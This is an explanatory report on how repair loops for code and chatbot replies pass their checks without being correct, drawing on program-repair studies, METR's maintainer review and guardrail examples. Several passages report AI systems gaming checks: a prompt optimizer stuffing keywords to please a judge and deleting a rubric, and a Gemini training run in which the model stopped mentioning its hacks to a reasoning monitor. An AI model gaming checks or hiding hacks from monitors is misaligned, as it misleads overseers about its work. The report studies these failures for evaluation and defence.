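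Suppose a bug has *c* correct candidate patches and *w* wrong ones that also pass the tests, and the tool tries candidates in random order until one passes. The chance that it stops at a correct patch is *c* / (*c* + *w*). With 2 correct candidates and 198 wrong ones, that is 1 in 100. Allowing a wider range of edits can raise *c*, but if *w* grows by a larger factor, the chance falls. Similarly, Long and Rinard found that when a tool accepted an early patch that passed the tests, enlarging its search space led to fewer correct repairs.

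Real tools do not try candidates at random, and a good order can greatly improve the odds of finding a correct patch. Prophet ranks candidates using a model trained on successful human patches. Of the 105 defects, Qi and colleagues list plausible patches from Prophet for 42 and correct ones for 15, while SPR had plausible patches for 41 and correct ones for 11. Both did far better than GenProg. A language model also starts with high-probability candidates, so its odds depend on how well those candidates match the intent. Wu and colleagues caution that the ratios Long and Rinard measured are specific to those older tools.

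### Real bugs in large Java programs

Results on homework exercises are a poor guide to how repair tools perform on software with thousands of tests. *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (Motwani, Soto and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment on 357 bugs that developers had introduced into five Java projects. It used GenProg, TrpAutoRepair and two tools that draw on patterns in human fixes, Par and SimFix. Each tool found a plausible patch for between 10.6% and 19.0% of the bugs.

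Motwani and colleagues generated independent tests from the developers' corrected code to judge the patches, and obtained thorough suites for 71 of the 106 bugs that at least one tool had patched. The share of patches that passed all the independent tests ranged from 13.8% for Par to 46.1% for SimFix. Some of the failures may be unfair, because tests generated from a developer's fix favour patches that behave like it.

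Average scores make the patches look much better than they were. The typical patched program passed about 96% of the independent tests, but the unrepaired programs had passed 98.3%. For each bug that a tool had patched, Motwani and colleagues took the tool's best patch and compared the program before and after. In 65.0% of these 137 cases, the patch left the program no better or made it worse. In 28.5%, it broke more tests than it fixed.

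They also found that larger guiding suites produced slightly better patches, while suites with higher coverage, which run more of the program's code, were associated with slightly worse ones. Both effects were extremely small. The coverage result appears to contradict Smith and colleagues, who had used the number of tests as a stand-in for coverage. Both studies found that extra guiding tests help at least a little, but neither gives a good reason to trust a repair because its guiding suite had high coverage.

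### Incomplete fixes and regressions in code

Yu and colleagues use a small function to show how the gaps in a test suite determine which kind of error gets through:

```
int f(int x) {
    if (x > 0 && x < 5)    // should be x < 8
        x++;
    else
        x--;
    return x;
}
```

The function should add 1 to every number from 1 to 7 and subtract 1 from all others. Because the condition stops at 5, the results for 5, 6 and 7 are wrong. Consider two patches that change only the upper limit:

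| Input | Right result | Original | Patch with `x < 7` | Patch with `x < 10` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 8 | 6 | **6** | 8 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | **9** |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | **10** |

The patch with `x < 7` is an incomplete fix because 7 still gives the wrong result, but it passes a suite that tests 0, 1, 6 and 8. The patch with `x < 10` repairs all three faulty inputs but introduces a regression on 8 and 9, which used to work. It passes a suite that tests 0, 1, 7 and 10. Both suites have four tests with correct expected results, and each patch fails the suite that the other passes.

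Both kinds of error are common in practice. Yu and colleagues ran Nopol, a tool that repairs faulty conditions in Java programs, on 224 real bugs, and it produced plausible patches for 42. Generated tests revealed incomplete fixes in 13 of these patches and regressions in 19; 6 patches had both problems. The remaining 16 passed all the generated tests, but Yu and colleagues read them and judged only 2 to be correct.

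Manual inspection can also miss wrong patches. An earlier study had judged five of Nopol's patches correct this way, but three of them failed generated tests, and two of the authors then confirmed that those three were wrong.

Regressions are easier to guard against because the original program gave the right result on those inputs. A test generator can run the unpatched `f` on 8, record the answer, 7, and require every patch to return it. On 7, the same method records the wrong answer, 6, and so requires patches to keep the bug. When Yu and colleagues let Nopol use such tests, regressions decreased in 16 of the 19 affected patches. Of the 13 incomplete fixes, two improved and two got worse.

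### Language models and coding agents

Unlike GenProg, language models can use the names, comments and bug reports that describe what a program is for. This should help, because the tests are no longer their only source of information about the intent. Recent studies suggest that it has made plausible patches more likely to be correct, but that some are still wrong.

#### Repairs written in a single attempt

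In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 832 Java bugs from the Defects4J collection, which Motwani and colleagues and Yu and colleagues had also used. Each model received the faulty functions and had one attempt, without tools. In some settings it also received tests and had to do a related task, such as predicting which lines a failing test would run. Depending on the model and the setting, between 21.0% and 55.9% of the patches passed the developers' tests.

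Two annotators then compared a sample of 812 repairs with the developers' own fixes and found 72.7% of them faulty. Most of the faulty repairs had failed a test or did not compile, but 16.38% of them, about 97, had passed every test. The 222 repairs without a fault had also passed, since a failed test counted as a fault. So roughly 97 of the 319 repairs that passed every test, or three in ten, were wrong. This is only an estimate for the sample, and it may be too high because the annotators marked a repair as faulty if it departed from what the developer intended, even by adding an unnecessary condition.

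The most common fault, accounting for 45.9% of the faulty repairs, was changing code that had not caused the bug. Only 12 repairs in the sample were narrow tricks aimed at the failing test. In one of these, a charting library crashed when a program copied an empty time series. The developer rewrote the copying method to duplicate the stored data properly. Claude's patch stopped the crash and passed every test, but it did so by adding a special case for empty series and leaving the old method in place for all others.

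#### What maintainers would accept

Coding agents can explore a whole project and run its tests before they submit a patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares automatic grading of such patches with the judgment of the software's maintainers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, and its grader accepts a patch that passes a set of tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

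METR also mixed in human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68 to account for the rejection of good patches. After this correction, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. The agents' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the grader.

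Maintainers rejected patches for several reasons, so half is not the rate of overfitting. Some patches did not solve the problem in the issue, some broke other code, and others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR's text does not give a count for each reason. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that many rejections were for functional errors rather than style. Bad style is not a wrong result in Qi and colleagues' sense, but it can still defeat the intent of whoever maintains the code.

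The agents had only one chance to submit, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after feedback, and METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. METR also made the conditions more lenient by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

The grader seldom rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches it had failed, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that such tests can be too strict elsewhere, because they were written to check one particular change.

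#### What has changed since 2015

For GenProg, 2 of the 18 defects with plausible patches had correct ones. In Cai and colleagues' sample, about seven in ten plausible repairs were correct. The studies used different programs and standards of correctness, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but those differences are unlikely to explain an improvement this large. Nopol is a closer comparison because it worked on some of the same Java projects, and only 2 of its 42 plausible patches were correct.

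The newer figures are also already dated. Cai and colleagues began their experiments in November 2025, and the agents in METR's study used models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when only the leading models of each period were included. It is therefore still unclear how often the agents of late 2026 overfit.

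### Cheating is a separate problem

A system can also pass a test by breaking the test's rules. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a form of cheating called solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task with information it was not meant to have and would not have in realistic use. Looking up the developer's published fix would be an example.

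A model can follow every instruction, make a real attempt to fix the bug and still overfit, writing a patch that passes the tests but is wrong in cases they don't cover. The models that Cai and colleagues tested had no tools, so they could not search for the developer's fix or tamper with the tests, yet about three in ten of their plausible repairs were wrong. In the refund shop, a rewriter that wrote "Refunds follow our policy" would be overfitting, whereas one that edited the guardrail's rule to permit "60 days" would be cheating.

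Cheating and overfitting require different evidence and remedies. UK AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions, whereas overfitting shows in the patch itself. Hidden tests can expose an overfitting patch, but a patch copied from the developer's fix would pass them. Blocking access to the fix prevents copying but doesn't close gaps in the test suite. A system with a low cheating rate can therefore still produce incorrect repairs.

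It may not be possible to tell from a patch alone whether the tests were sabotaged deliberately. The patch that made PHP exit with code 0 looks like sabotage, but it came from an automatic search that had no representation of what a test was.

### What to expect from rewritten text

The gap between plausible and correct repairs should also appear in text, because any system that returns the first candidate its check accepts may return one that is wrong in a way the check doesn't detect. It should also be easy to pass a check on text by deleting content. Text may be more vulnerable to this than code, because a rule like the refund shop's has no already-passing tests to protect what works.

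The harm to nearly correct programs is probably the most relevant finding for guardrails. A typical flagged reply has one bad sentence among several good ones, and some flagged replies have nothing wrong with them, so a rewrite can damage more than it improves. Testing whether a guardrail helps therefore requires comparing the rewritten replies with the original drafts. A high score for the rewrites is not enough, since the patched Java programs had a 96% pass rate and the unpatched ones had still done better.

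The advantage of recorded behaviour only partly applies to rewrites. A guardrail can compare a rewrite with its draft to check whether true statements have disappeared, but only if the true statements have been identified first. Otherwise it also preserves the draft's errors, just as a test recorded from the faulty `f` preserves the wrong answer for 7.

The deletion rates from program repair probably do not apply to language models that rewrite replies. GenProg could make so few kinds of edit that removing a feature was often the easiest way to pass the tests. A language model can write the correct refund terms if someone has given it the policy. How often it deletes them instead depends on the model, its instructions and the information it receives, and only tests on rewritten text can measure that. The findings on coverage are even less useful, because they were weak and contradictory for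 code, and a reply has no lines or branches to run.

Human judgment will also be noisier for text than these studies might suggest. Qi and colleagues could support each verdict of "incorrect" with a failing test, but a reviewer who finds a rewritten reply unhelpful has no such proof. Even the maintainers in METR's study, who were experts on their own projects, rejected about a third of the patches those projects had once accepted. A 40% rejection rate for a guardrail's rewrites therefore means little until the same reviewers have also judged some good replies, without knowing which are which.

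## Why repeated attempts select for the checker's mistakes

A higher limit on attempts lets more repairs pass the checker, both right and wrong. The number of wrong ones tends to grow more, because the replies that go through many attempts are usually the ones the rewriter is least able to fix.

### The arithmetic of retrying

Each attempt to repair a single flagged reply has three possible outcomes: the checker accepts a correct repair, with probability *a*; it accepts a wrong repair, with probability *b*; or it rejects the attempt, with probability *r* = 1 − *a* − *b*. For now, we assume that the attempts are independent and that the loop stops at the first acceptance.

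The loop reaches attempt *n* only if the checker has rejected every earlier one, which happens with probability *r*ⁿ⁻¹. If the loop allows *k* attempts, the chances of releasing a correct or a wrong repair are:

- **Correct:** *a*(1 + *r* + … + *r*ᵏ⁻¹) = *a*(1 − *r*ᵏ) / (*a* + *b*)
- **Wrong:** *b*(1 + *r* + … + *r*ᵏ⁻¹) = *b*(1 − *r*ᵏ) / (*a* + *b*)

The share of accepted repairs that are wrong is the chance of accepting a wrong repair divided by the sum of both chances. The factor containing *k* cancels, which leaves *b* / (*a* + *b*). For one reply, the limit on attempts therefore affects how likely the loop is to release a repair, but not how likely a released repair is to be wrong. The same was true of the odds of finding a correct patch by trying candidates in random order.

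A guardrail handles many replies, though, and some are harder to repair than others. Suppose that half of the flagged replies are easy, with *a* = 0.80 and *b* = 0.02, and half are hard, with *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.10. The hard ones might concern a policy that the rewriter has never received, so it can only guess. At any limit, 2.4% of accepted repairs are wrong for the easy replies and 83.3% for the hard ones. Out of 1,000 flagged replies, the loop releases:

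| Attempts allowed | Accepted | Correct | Wrong | Wrong share of accepted repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 410 | 60 | 13% |
| 2 | 597 | 491 | 106 | 18% |
| 5 | 736 | 527 | 209 | 28% |
| 10 | 861 | 548 | 313 | 36% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 571 | 429 | 43% |

Going from one attempt to ten raises the pass rate from 47% to 86%. It also nearly triples the wrong share, not because the rewriter or the checker gets worse, but because the mix of replies still in the loop changes. The first attempt leaves 90 easy replies and 440 hard ones, and by the sixth attempt practically all the remaining replies are hard. Attempts six to ten add 21 correct repairs and 104 wrong ones.

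In the extreme case, the rewriter cannot fix a reply at all, so every rewrite it produces is wrong. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong rewrites, a single attempt lets 5% of these replies through, and ten attempts let 40% through.

#### When to stop

The best number of attempts depends on how much worse a wrong repair is than the fallback message. We can score each correct repair as 1, each fallback message as 0 and each wrong repair as −*C*. In the example, the second attempt adds 81 correct repairs and 46 wrong ones, and the third adds 21 correct and 39 wrong. The loop should stop after two attempts if *C* is 1, and after one if *C* is 2. If *C* is 7 or more, even the first attempt does more harm than good, and the guardrail should go straight to the fallback.

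Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, did a similar calculation with real model outputs. They had language models write at least 200 solutions to each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used the benchmark's own tests as the checker and a much larger hidden suite to determine which accepted solutions were right. Even ignoring the compute used, the best number of attempts was often below 10 when wrong solutions were penalized, and it could be zero for a weak model and a high penalty.

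Accepted solutions from weaker models were also wrong more often. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model can't catch up by retrying. A guardrail that uses a weak rewriter and allows many retries could have the same problem. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed it if they had used the same tests to accept and grade solutions. A guardrail's pass rate after repair likewise hides these errors when it comes from the checker that guided the repairs.

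#### False alarms make it worse

Some checkers, such as programs that verify formal proofs, practically never accept a wrong answer, so *b* is effectively zero. Stroebl and colleagues point out that false alarms then matter less, because the loop can keep trying until a right answer passes.

When *b* is above zero, false alarms do more harm. A checker that wrongly rejects half of the correct repairs halves *a* but leaves *b* unchanged. In the example, the share of accepted repairs that are wrong then rises from 2.4% to 4.8% for easy replies and from 83% to 91% for hard ones. The refund shop's stricter rule, which rejected a good rewrite for spelling out "thirty days", would also raise this share.

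Improving the checker may not be enough to fix the hard replies. Halving their *b* to 0.05 still leaves 71% of the accepted repairs wrong, because the rewriter rarely finds a right one. Giving the rewriter the missing policy may help more. If that raised *a* to 0.60 and left *b* at 0.10, 14% of the accepted repairs would be wrong.

More attempts also do little to reduce faults that the check ignores. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied solutions to maths problems that an automatic grader accepted because the final answer was right. Human annotators checked them for faulty reasoning. Generating more solutions and choosing among them with a scoring model did not significantly reduce how often accepted solutions had faulty reasoning. These false positives most affected a measure that counts a problem as solved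 if any of several attempts gives the right answer. That measure resembles the pass rate of a loop that stops at the first acceptance.

### What changes when the rewriter gets feedback

Real attempts are seldom independent, because most loops give the rewriter some feedback on what went wrong. That feedback can raise *a*, *b* or both. Sending the shop's rewriter the full refund policy should mainly raise *a*. Only telling it not to mention other periods can raise *b*, because a reply that mentions no period also passes.

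#### Patches revised to pass a generated test

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when coding systems revise patches to pass model-written tests. Several systems do this because bug reports seldom come with tests. The study used 449 Python issues from TDD-Bench Verified, a benchmark derived from SWE-bench Verified.

For each issue, one system wrote a patch and another, using the same language model, wrote a test from the issue's description. If the patch failed the test, a refinement loop gave the model the error logs and let it revise the patch or the test, up to 15 times. The developers' own tests stayed hidden throughout.

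| Patches | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the generated test without refinement | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Passed the generated test only after refinement | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| All that passed the generated test | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

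Refinement raised the overall failure rate by only three or four percentage points because it led few additional patches to pass. But those patches were wrong far more often than the ones that had passed without refinement.

One of the issues concerned Django, a framework for building websites, which displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double quotes. The generated test checked one simple value. The refined patch converted data to JSON and passed this test, but it displayed the placeholder for an empty field for any data that JSON cannot represent. The developers' test passes only if the data itself appears in that case.

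The refined patches were probably so poor for two reasons. The loop received only issues on which the first patch had failed the generated test, so a disproportionate number of them were probably hard. It also showed the model what the test required. Ahmed and colleagues then withheld the generated test and told the model only whether its patch had passed. Fewer patches passed, 18 for Claude and 17 for GPT-4o, but 72.2% and 70.6% of them failed the hidden tests. When they also withheld the extra diagnostic information, 14 and 16 patches passed, and 57.1% and 68.8% of those failed the hidden tests.

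These groups are too small to show which setting was best, but they suggest that hiding the test's content does not solve the problem. They also fit the idea that hard issues caused much of the trouble. However, even a verdict alone is feedback, so the experiment does not fully separate the two reasons.

A test written by the same model adds another weakness. Wu and colleagues warn that a generated test can repeat the misreading of the issue that led to the broken patch, in which case the test would accept the patch.

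The generated tests also rejected some correct patches. With the tests visible, eight of Claude's refined patches solved their issues, but the original patch had already solved one of those issues. For two other issues, the original patch passed the developers' tests but failed the generated test, and the loop replaced it with a wrong one. The net gain was therefore five solved issues.

Finally, Ahmed and colleagues let the loop use the developers' tests instead of generated ones. Of the patches that passed these tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's still broke something that older tests covered. These rates are much lower than the earlier ones but not directly comparable, because only the older tests remained to catch mistakes. Both models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the size of the problem may have changed.

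#### An author and a judge with the same history

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one language model acted as both author and judge of college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay and suggested changes, and the author revised it. Human annotators scored the same essays using the same rubric, but each annotator saw only one version of any essay.

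When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, the judge rated the revisions much higher than humans did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed level. Pan and colleagues also gave the essays one at a time to another GPT-3.5 judge that hadn't seen the earlier exchange, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the repeated exchange, not just from using GPT-3.5 as a judge. GPT-4 inflated its ratings less, and the human scores of its essays rose in the later rounds.

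The researchers then varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. When the author and the judge saw the same number, there was a clear gap between the judge's scores and the human ones, even with one round each, and the gap was wider with three. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, even though one role had more information than in the one-round setting. Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and a judge built on the same model misread the rubric in similar ways, and that sharing a history makes this worse.

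The experiment started from only 23 essays and used models that are now old, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect today. But it suggests an easy precaution. A guardrail can check each rewrite in a new session that contains the request, the policy and the text, but not the earlier attempts or the rewriter's explanations. The rewriter could still learn what the checker accepts.

### Searching for a higher score

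A system can also revise the instructions that produce its outputs, so a single accepted change affects every later case. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running such a system on contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. One language model, the optimizer, rewrote a prompt, and the system kept or rejected the new version based on scores from a judge, which was often another language model.

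In one case, the judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human contract reviewers and weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimizer changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation included boilerplate full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

Wahi classifies this as reward hacking, meaning the system improves its score without doing the task any better. The optimizer broke no rule, so by the distinction used for code it is overfitting rather than cheating. Some of the explanations may have been sound, because Wahi also found that the judge failed good explanations that lacked an expected phrase. If so, adding the boilerplate led the judge to pass sound explanations it had wrongly failed, as well as unsound ones it should have kept failing.

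The code around a judge can cause the same problem. An early prototype used an optimizer to improve a judge that rated software from 1 to 5, and the optimizer replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose that the program could not parse, so the program recorded a default score of 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer on average to the human scores than the original judge's many 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system chose the prompt without the rubric as the best version. A person discovered this in an audit.

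A guardrail has a similar weakness if it accepts a reply when the checker times out or returns an unreadable verdict. If this happens on 2% of attempts, most of those count toward *b* for a hard reply, and every retry is another chance for it to happen.

False alarms can also mislead the search. A bug in the software that imported human feedback had labelled a contract as compliant even though it lacked some mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge relied on the label and marked the report as an error. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job.

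#### Trying to fix the judge

Wahi first tried to improve the judge that rated software by rewriting its instructions. Four rounds of tighter definitions and extra rules lowered its exact agreement with the reference scores from 46.3% to 42.6%. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score, with the same rubric, raised agreement to 51.9%. This was a useful gain, but the judge still disagreed with the reference almost half the time. Another model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 software directories, so the figures only partly measure agreement with people.

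A judge can overfit to the examples used to tune it. One version of the judge's prompt reached 80% agreement on the 15 directories used to adjust it, but only 51.9% on the full set. Someone who repeatedly edits a guardrail's checker until it handles a few familiar examples could similarly overestimate its accuracy.

Wahi's later system rejects any change that fails its fixed rules, even if a language model approves it. A reviewing model still checks changes for faults that the rules cannot express, and after a rejection the optimizer may revise its proposal up to three times. The optimizer retains the reviewer's earlier objections, which makes revision efficient. Wahi acknowledges that a proposal accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better suited to that reviewer. The system reversed six changes that the reviewer had approved after they lowered the measured pass rate,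 in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The report is one engineer's account of internal systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Most of its figures come from single runs, and most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases. The report is good evidence that these failures occur in practice, but it cannot show how common they are.

### When refinement helps

Retrying also produces more correct repairs. In the worked example, increasing the attempts from one to ten raises the number of correct repairs from 410 to 548. A company whose fallback is nearly as bad as a wrong answer might accept more wrong repairs in exchange. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, the number of patches that passed both the generated and the hidden tests rose from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o.

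Repeated revision also fixes some kinds of fault better than others. In the essay experiment, both the judge's and the human annotators' scores for grammar and punctuation kept rising as GPT-3.5 revised, but the human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one round or later fell. A model can probably apply a rubric's advice on commas more easily than its advice on developing an idea. By the same reasoning, a loop should be more dependable for correcting a date against a source than for making a reply more helpful.

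Wahi's strongest evidence of real improvement comes from a suite of 100 contract cases. The system used 81 to revise the prompt and withheld the other 19 from the optimizer. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases and by 10.5 on the withheld 19. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. They suggest that the optimizer had not simply memorised the 81 cases, but a 10.5-point gain on 19 cases is only two more passes. A language model also judged both groups, so a prompt that exploited the judge's mistakes could have raised both scores.

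Retries are therefore most promising when they give the rewriter information it lacked, such as the policy or the missing source. A retry that only repeats the rejection adds little to *a* for a hard reply, so the guardrail may do better to use the fallback or send the reply to a stronger model.

### Training on what the checker accepted

An operator can undo a bad prompt by restoring the old one, but training builds the checker's mistakes into the model, where they are harder to find and remove.

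In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, an influential method of training models on revised answers. In its first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against written principles and rewrote them. Anthropic then trained a model on the rewritten answers so that it would give safer answers without needing to revise them. The method reduced the need for people to label harmful outputs, but such training can also teach a model any fault the critic missed.

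Stroebl and colleagues raise the same concern about training sets made by generating answers until a checker accepts one. Such sets can include wrong answers marked as right, and a model trained with an imperfect checker may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses. In the worked example with ten attempts, more than a third of the accepted repairs would be bad training examples.

Suppose the refund shop trained its chatbot on accepted rewrites, many of which read "Refunds follow our policy." The chatbot might start to write that sentence in its first drafts. Those drafts would pass the rule, so the guardrail would flag fewer replies, and the shop could easily mistake the drop for success.

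#### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has reported a case in which training changed the text a check covered without removing the behaviour behind it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

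Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

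In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less. It does not establish that the penalty also caused the 26% increase, because hacking can become more common during training for other reasons.

The pressure on the reasoning in this run was similar to the pressure on a rewrite, although the reasoning was not a repair. A monitor that only counted mentions of hacking would have recorded a large improvement while the model's solutions showed more signs of hacking. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

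## Repairs of unsupported factual claims

When an answer is mostly right, a guardrail can try to change only the wrong parts. Claim-level repair splits the answer into single factual statements, checks each against a source, and deletes, replaces or rewrites those that fail. The original refund reply would become two claims, that customers have 60 days and that they need no receipt.

Repair systems make different errors depending on how they handle a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Some treat missing support as a failure, so they tend to delete too much. Others change a claim only if a passage contradicts it, which lets vague statements through. Two studies from 2026 examined one system of each kind.

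### Three repairs of the same answers

Mulakkayala and colleagues at Leiden University compared deletion, replacement and rewriting on 916 answers that a trained detector had flagged out of 2,700 from the RAGTruth benchmark. In RAGTruth, language models answer questions, summarise articles or turn structured data into prose, and human annotators have marked passages that the source does not support.

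A rule-based program split the answers into 7,926 claims. For each claim, the language model Qwen-2.5-32B had to say whether the source supported it, and the pipeline used the probabilities of its two possible replies to calculate a score:

P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 went to repair. The deletion strategy removed all of them. The replacement strategy replaced each claim with the source fragment that overlapped it most, and deleted the claim if the fragment failed the pipeline's checks on new text. The rewriting strategy used a smaller Qwen model to write a new version of each claim, tried source text if that version failed, and deleted the claim if both failed.

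Three language models then judged the complete answers. An answer counted as hallucinatory if the judge marked at least one unsupported passage.

| Strategy | Claims deleted | Text kept | Hallucinatory, Qwen | Hallucinatory, Llama | Hallucinatory, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deletion | 3,014 | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replacement | 2,248 | 75% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
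| Rewriting | 1,642 | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

Deletion lowered judged hallucination the most and kept the least text, while rewriting did the reverse. All three judges ranked the strategies in the same order, although the small difference between replacement and rewriting was not statistically significant for Llama. The rewriting strategy also deleted more than half of the flagged claims, and only 913 ended up as rewrites.

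#### Shorter answers give a judge less to flag

Deletion may score better partly because it shortens the answer. Suppose that every claim in an answer is true and that a judge wrongly flags each one with probability 0.15, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one of *n* claims is 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 77% for nine claims and 62% for six. Deleting any three of nine true claims would therefore seem to improve the answer, because it lowers the chance of a flag by 15 percentage points.

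The experiment had no condition that deleted claims at random, so it does not show how much of the 39-point drop under Qwen came from this effect. Such a condition would serve the same purpose as the delete-only tool that Qi and colleagues built to test program repair.

#### The judges disagreed about the size of the effect

Deletion lowered the hallucination rate by 39.2 points with Qwen as the judge, 26.1 with Llama and 4.3 with Gemma. Gemma flagged at least 94% of answers in every condition, so its ratings could hardly show an improvement. The same Qwen model had also chosen which claims to repair, which probably helps explain why the drop was largest with Qwen as judge. Mulakkayala and colleagues added the other two judges because of this overlap.

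They also calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.48 between pairs of judges. On the original answers, kappa between each judge and the human annotators was 0.32 for Qwen, 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma. The order of the three strategies is therefore much better supported than any of the percentages. All the models are old by the standards of late 2026.

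### Text that stays while the meaning goes

The share of text kept is a poor measure of what a reader keeps. Here are two of the flagged claims, with the result of each strategy other than deletion:

| Flagged claim | Source text used as a replacement | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." | "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." | "The ambiance is classy and casual." |
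| "Scroll down to the Default browser section." | An instruction that begins "Step 4" and names the Web browser section | "Scroll down to see the Web browser section." |

The browser rewrite is a correct repair because it fixes the section name and keeps the instruction. The source text also has the right name, but its step number makes little sense outside the original list.

The restaurant replacement is much worse. A reader who wanted to know about the atmosphere gets a complaint about the menu instead. The verifier accepted the complaint because the source supports it. The pipeline also counted the claim as retained, and the new sentence's characters raised the share of text kept. This repair did better than deletion on both measures, although deletion would probably have served the reader better.

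### False alarms and answers that needed no repair

The Leiden verifier caught most faulty claims, with a recall of 0.858, but its precision was only 0.401. A stricter cut-off would not have solved the false-alarm problem. When Mulakkayala and colleagues flagged only claims scoring below 0.1, precision rose to just 0.464 and recall fell to 0.789.

Annotators had found nothing wrong with 176 of the 916 answers, but these flags led the pipeline to edit 83.5% of those 176. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited answer. Across all 176, deletion kept 74.6% of the text and rewriting kept 90.0%.

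Some of those answers probably did contain errors. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, re-examined 2,675 answers from the same part of RAGTruth. A language model picked out 1,546 whose labels looked doubtful, and two of the researchers reviewed them. They found at least one unsupported passage in 676 answers that the original annotators had marked as clean, nearly four in ten of the clean answers. Many of the errors were small, such as an answer that mentioned "100 passengers and 5 crew" where the source gave 100 people in total.

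The verifier's true precision may therefore be well above 0.401, and some of the edits to clean answers may have removed real errors. Mulakkayala and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which edits did this and which damaged sound answers. The judges' ratings cannot settle the question either, because the judges called between 74% and 98% of the clean answers hallucinatory even before any repair.

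### When deletion leaves nothing

An answer with no claims has no unsupported claims, so a system that deletes everything gets a perfect score for factual support. This matters for methods such as conformal filtering, which promises that a target share of answers will contain only supported claims. The filter scores each claim and deletes those below a cut-off set using annotated examples. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) reports that such a filter raised the share of fully factual outputs on FActScore, a test of biographies, from about 25% to 80% while keeping around half of the claims.

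A high target can cost much more than that. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied a conformal filter to answers that GPT-6 Luna wrote after searching for evidence. Let *N* be the event that at least one claim survives the filter, and *S* the event that every surviving claim is supported. An empty answer counts as supported, so

Pr(*S*) = 1 − Pr(*N*) + Pr(*N*) · Pr(*S* | *N*).

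At a target of 95%, only 17.2% of answers in the Natural Questions set still had any content, and 89.1% of those were fully supported. The formula gives a support rate of about 98% because it counts the other 83% of answers, which were blank, as supported.

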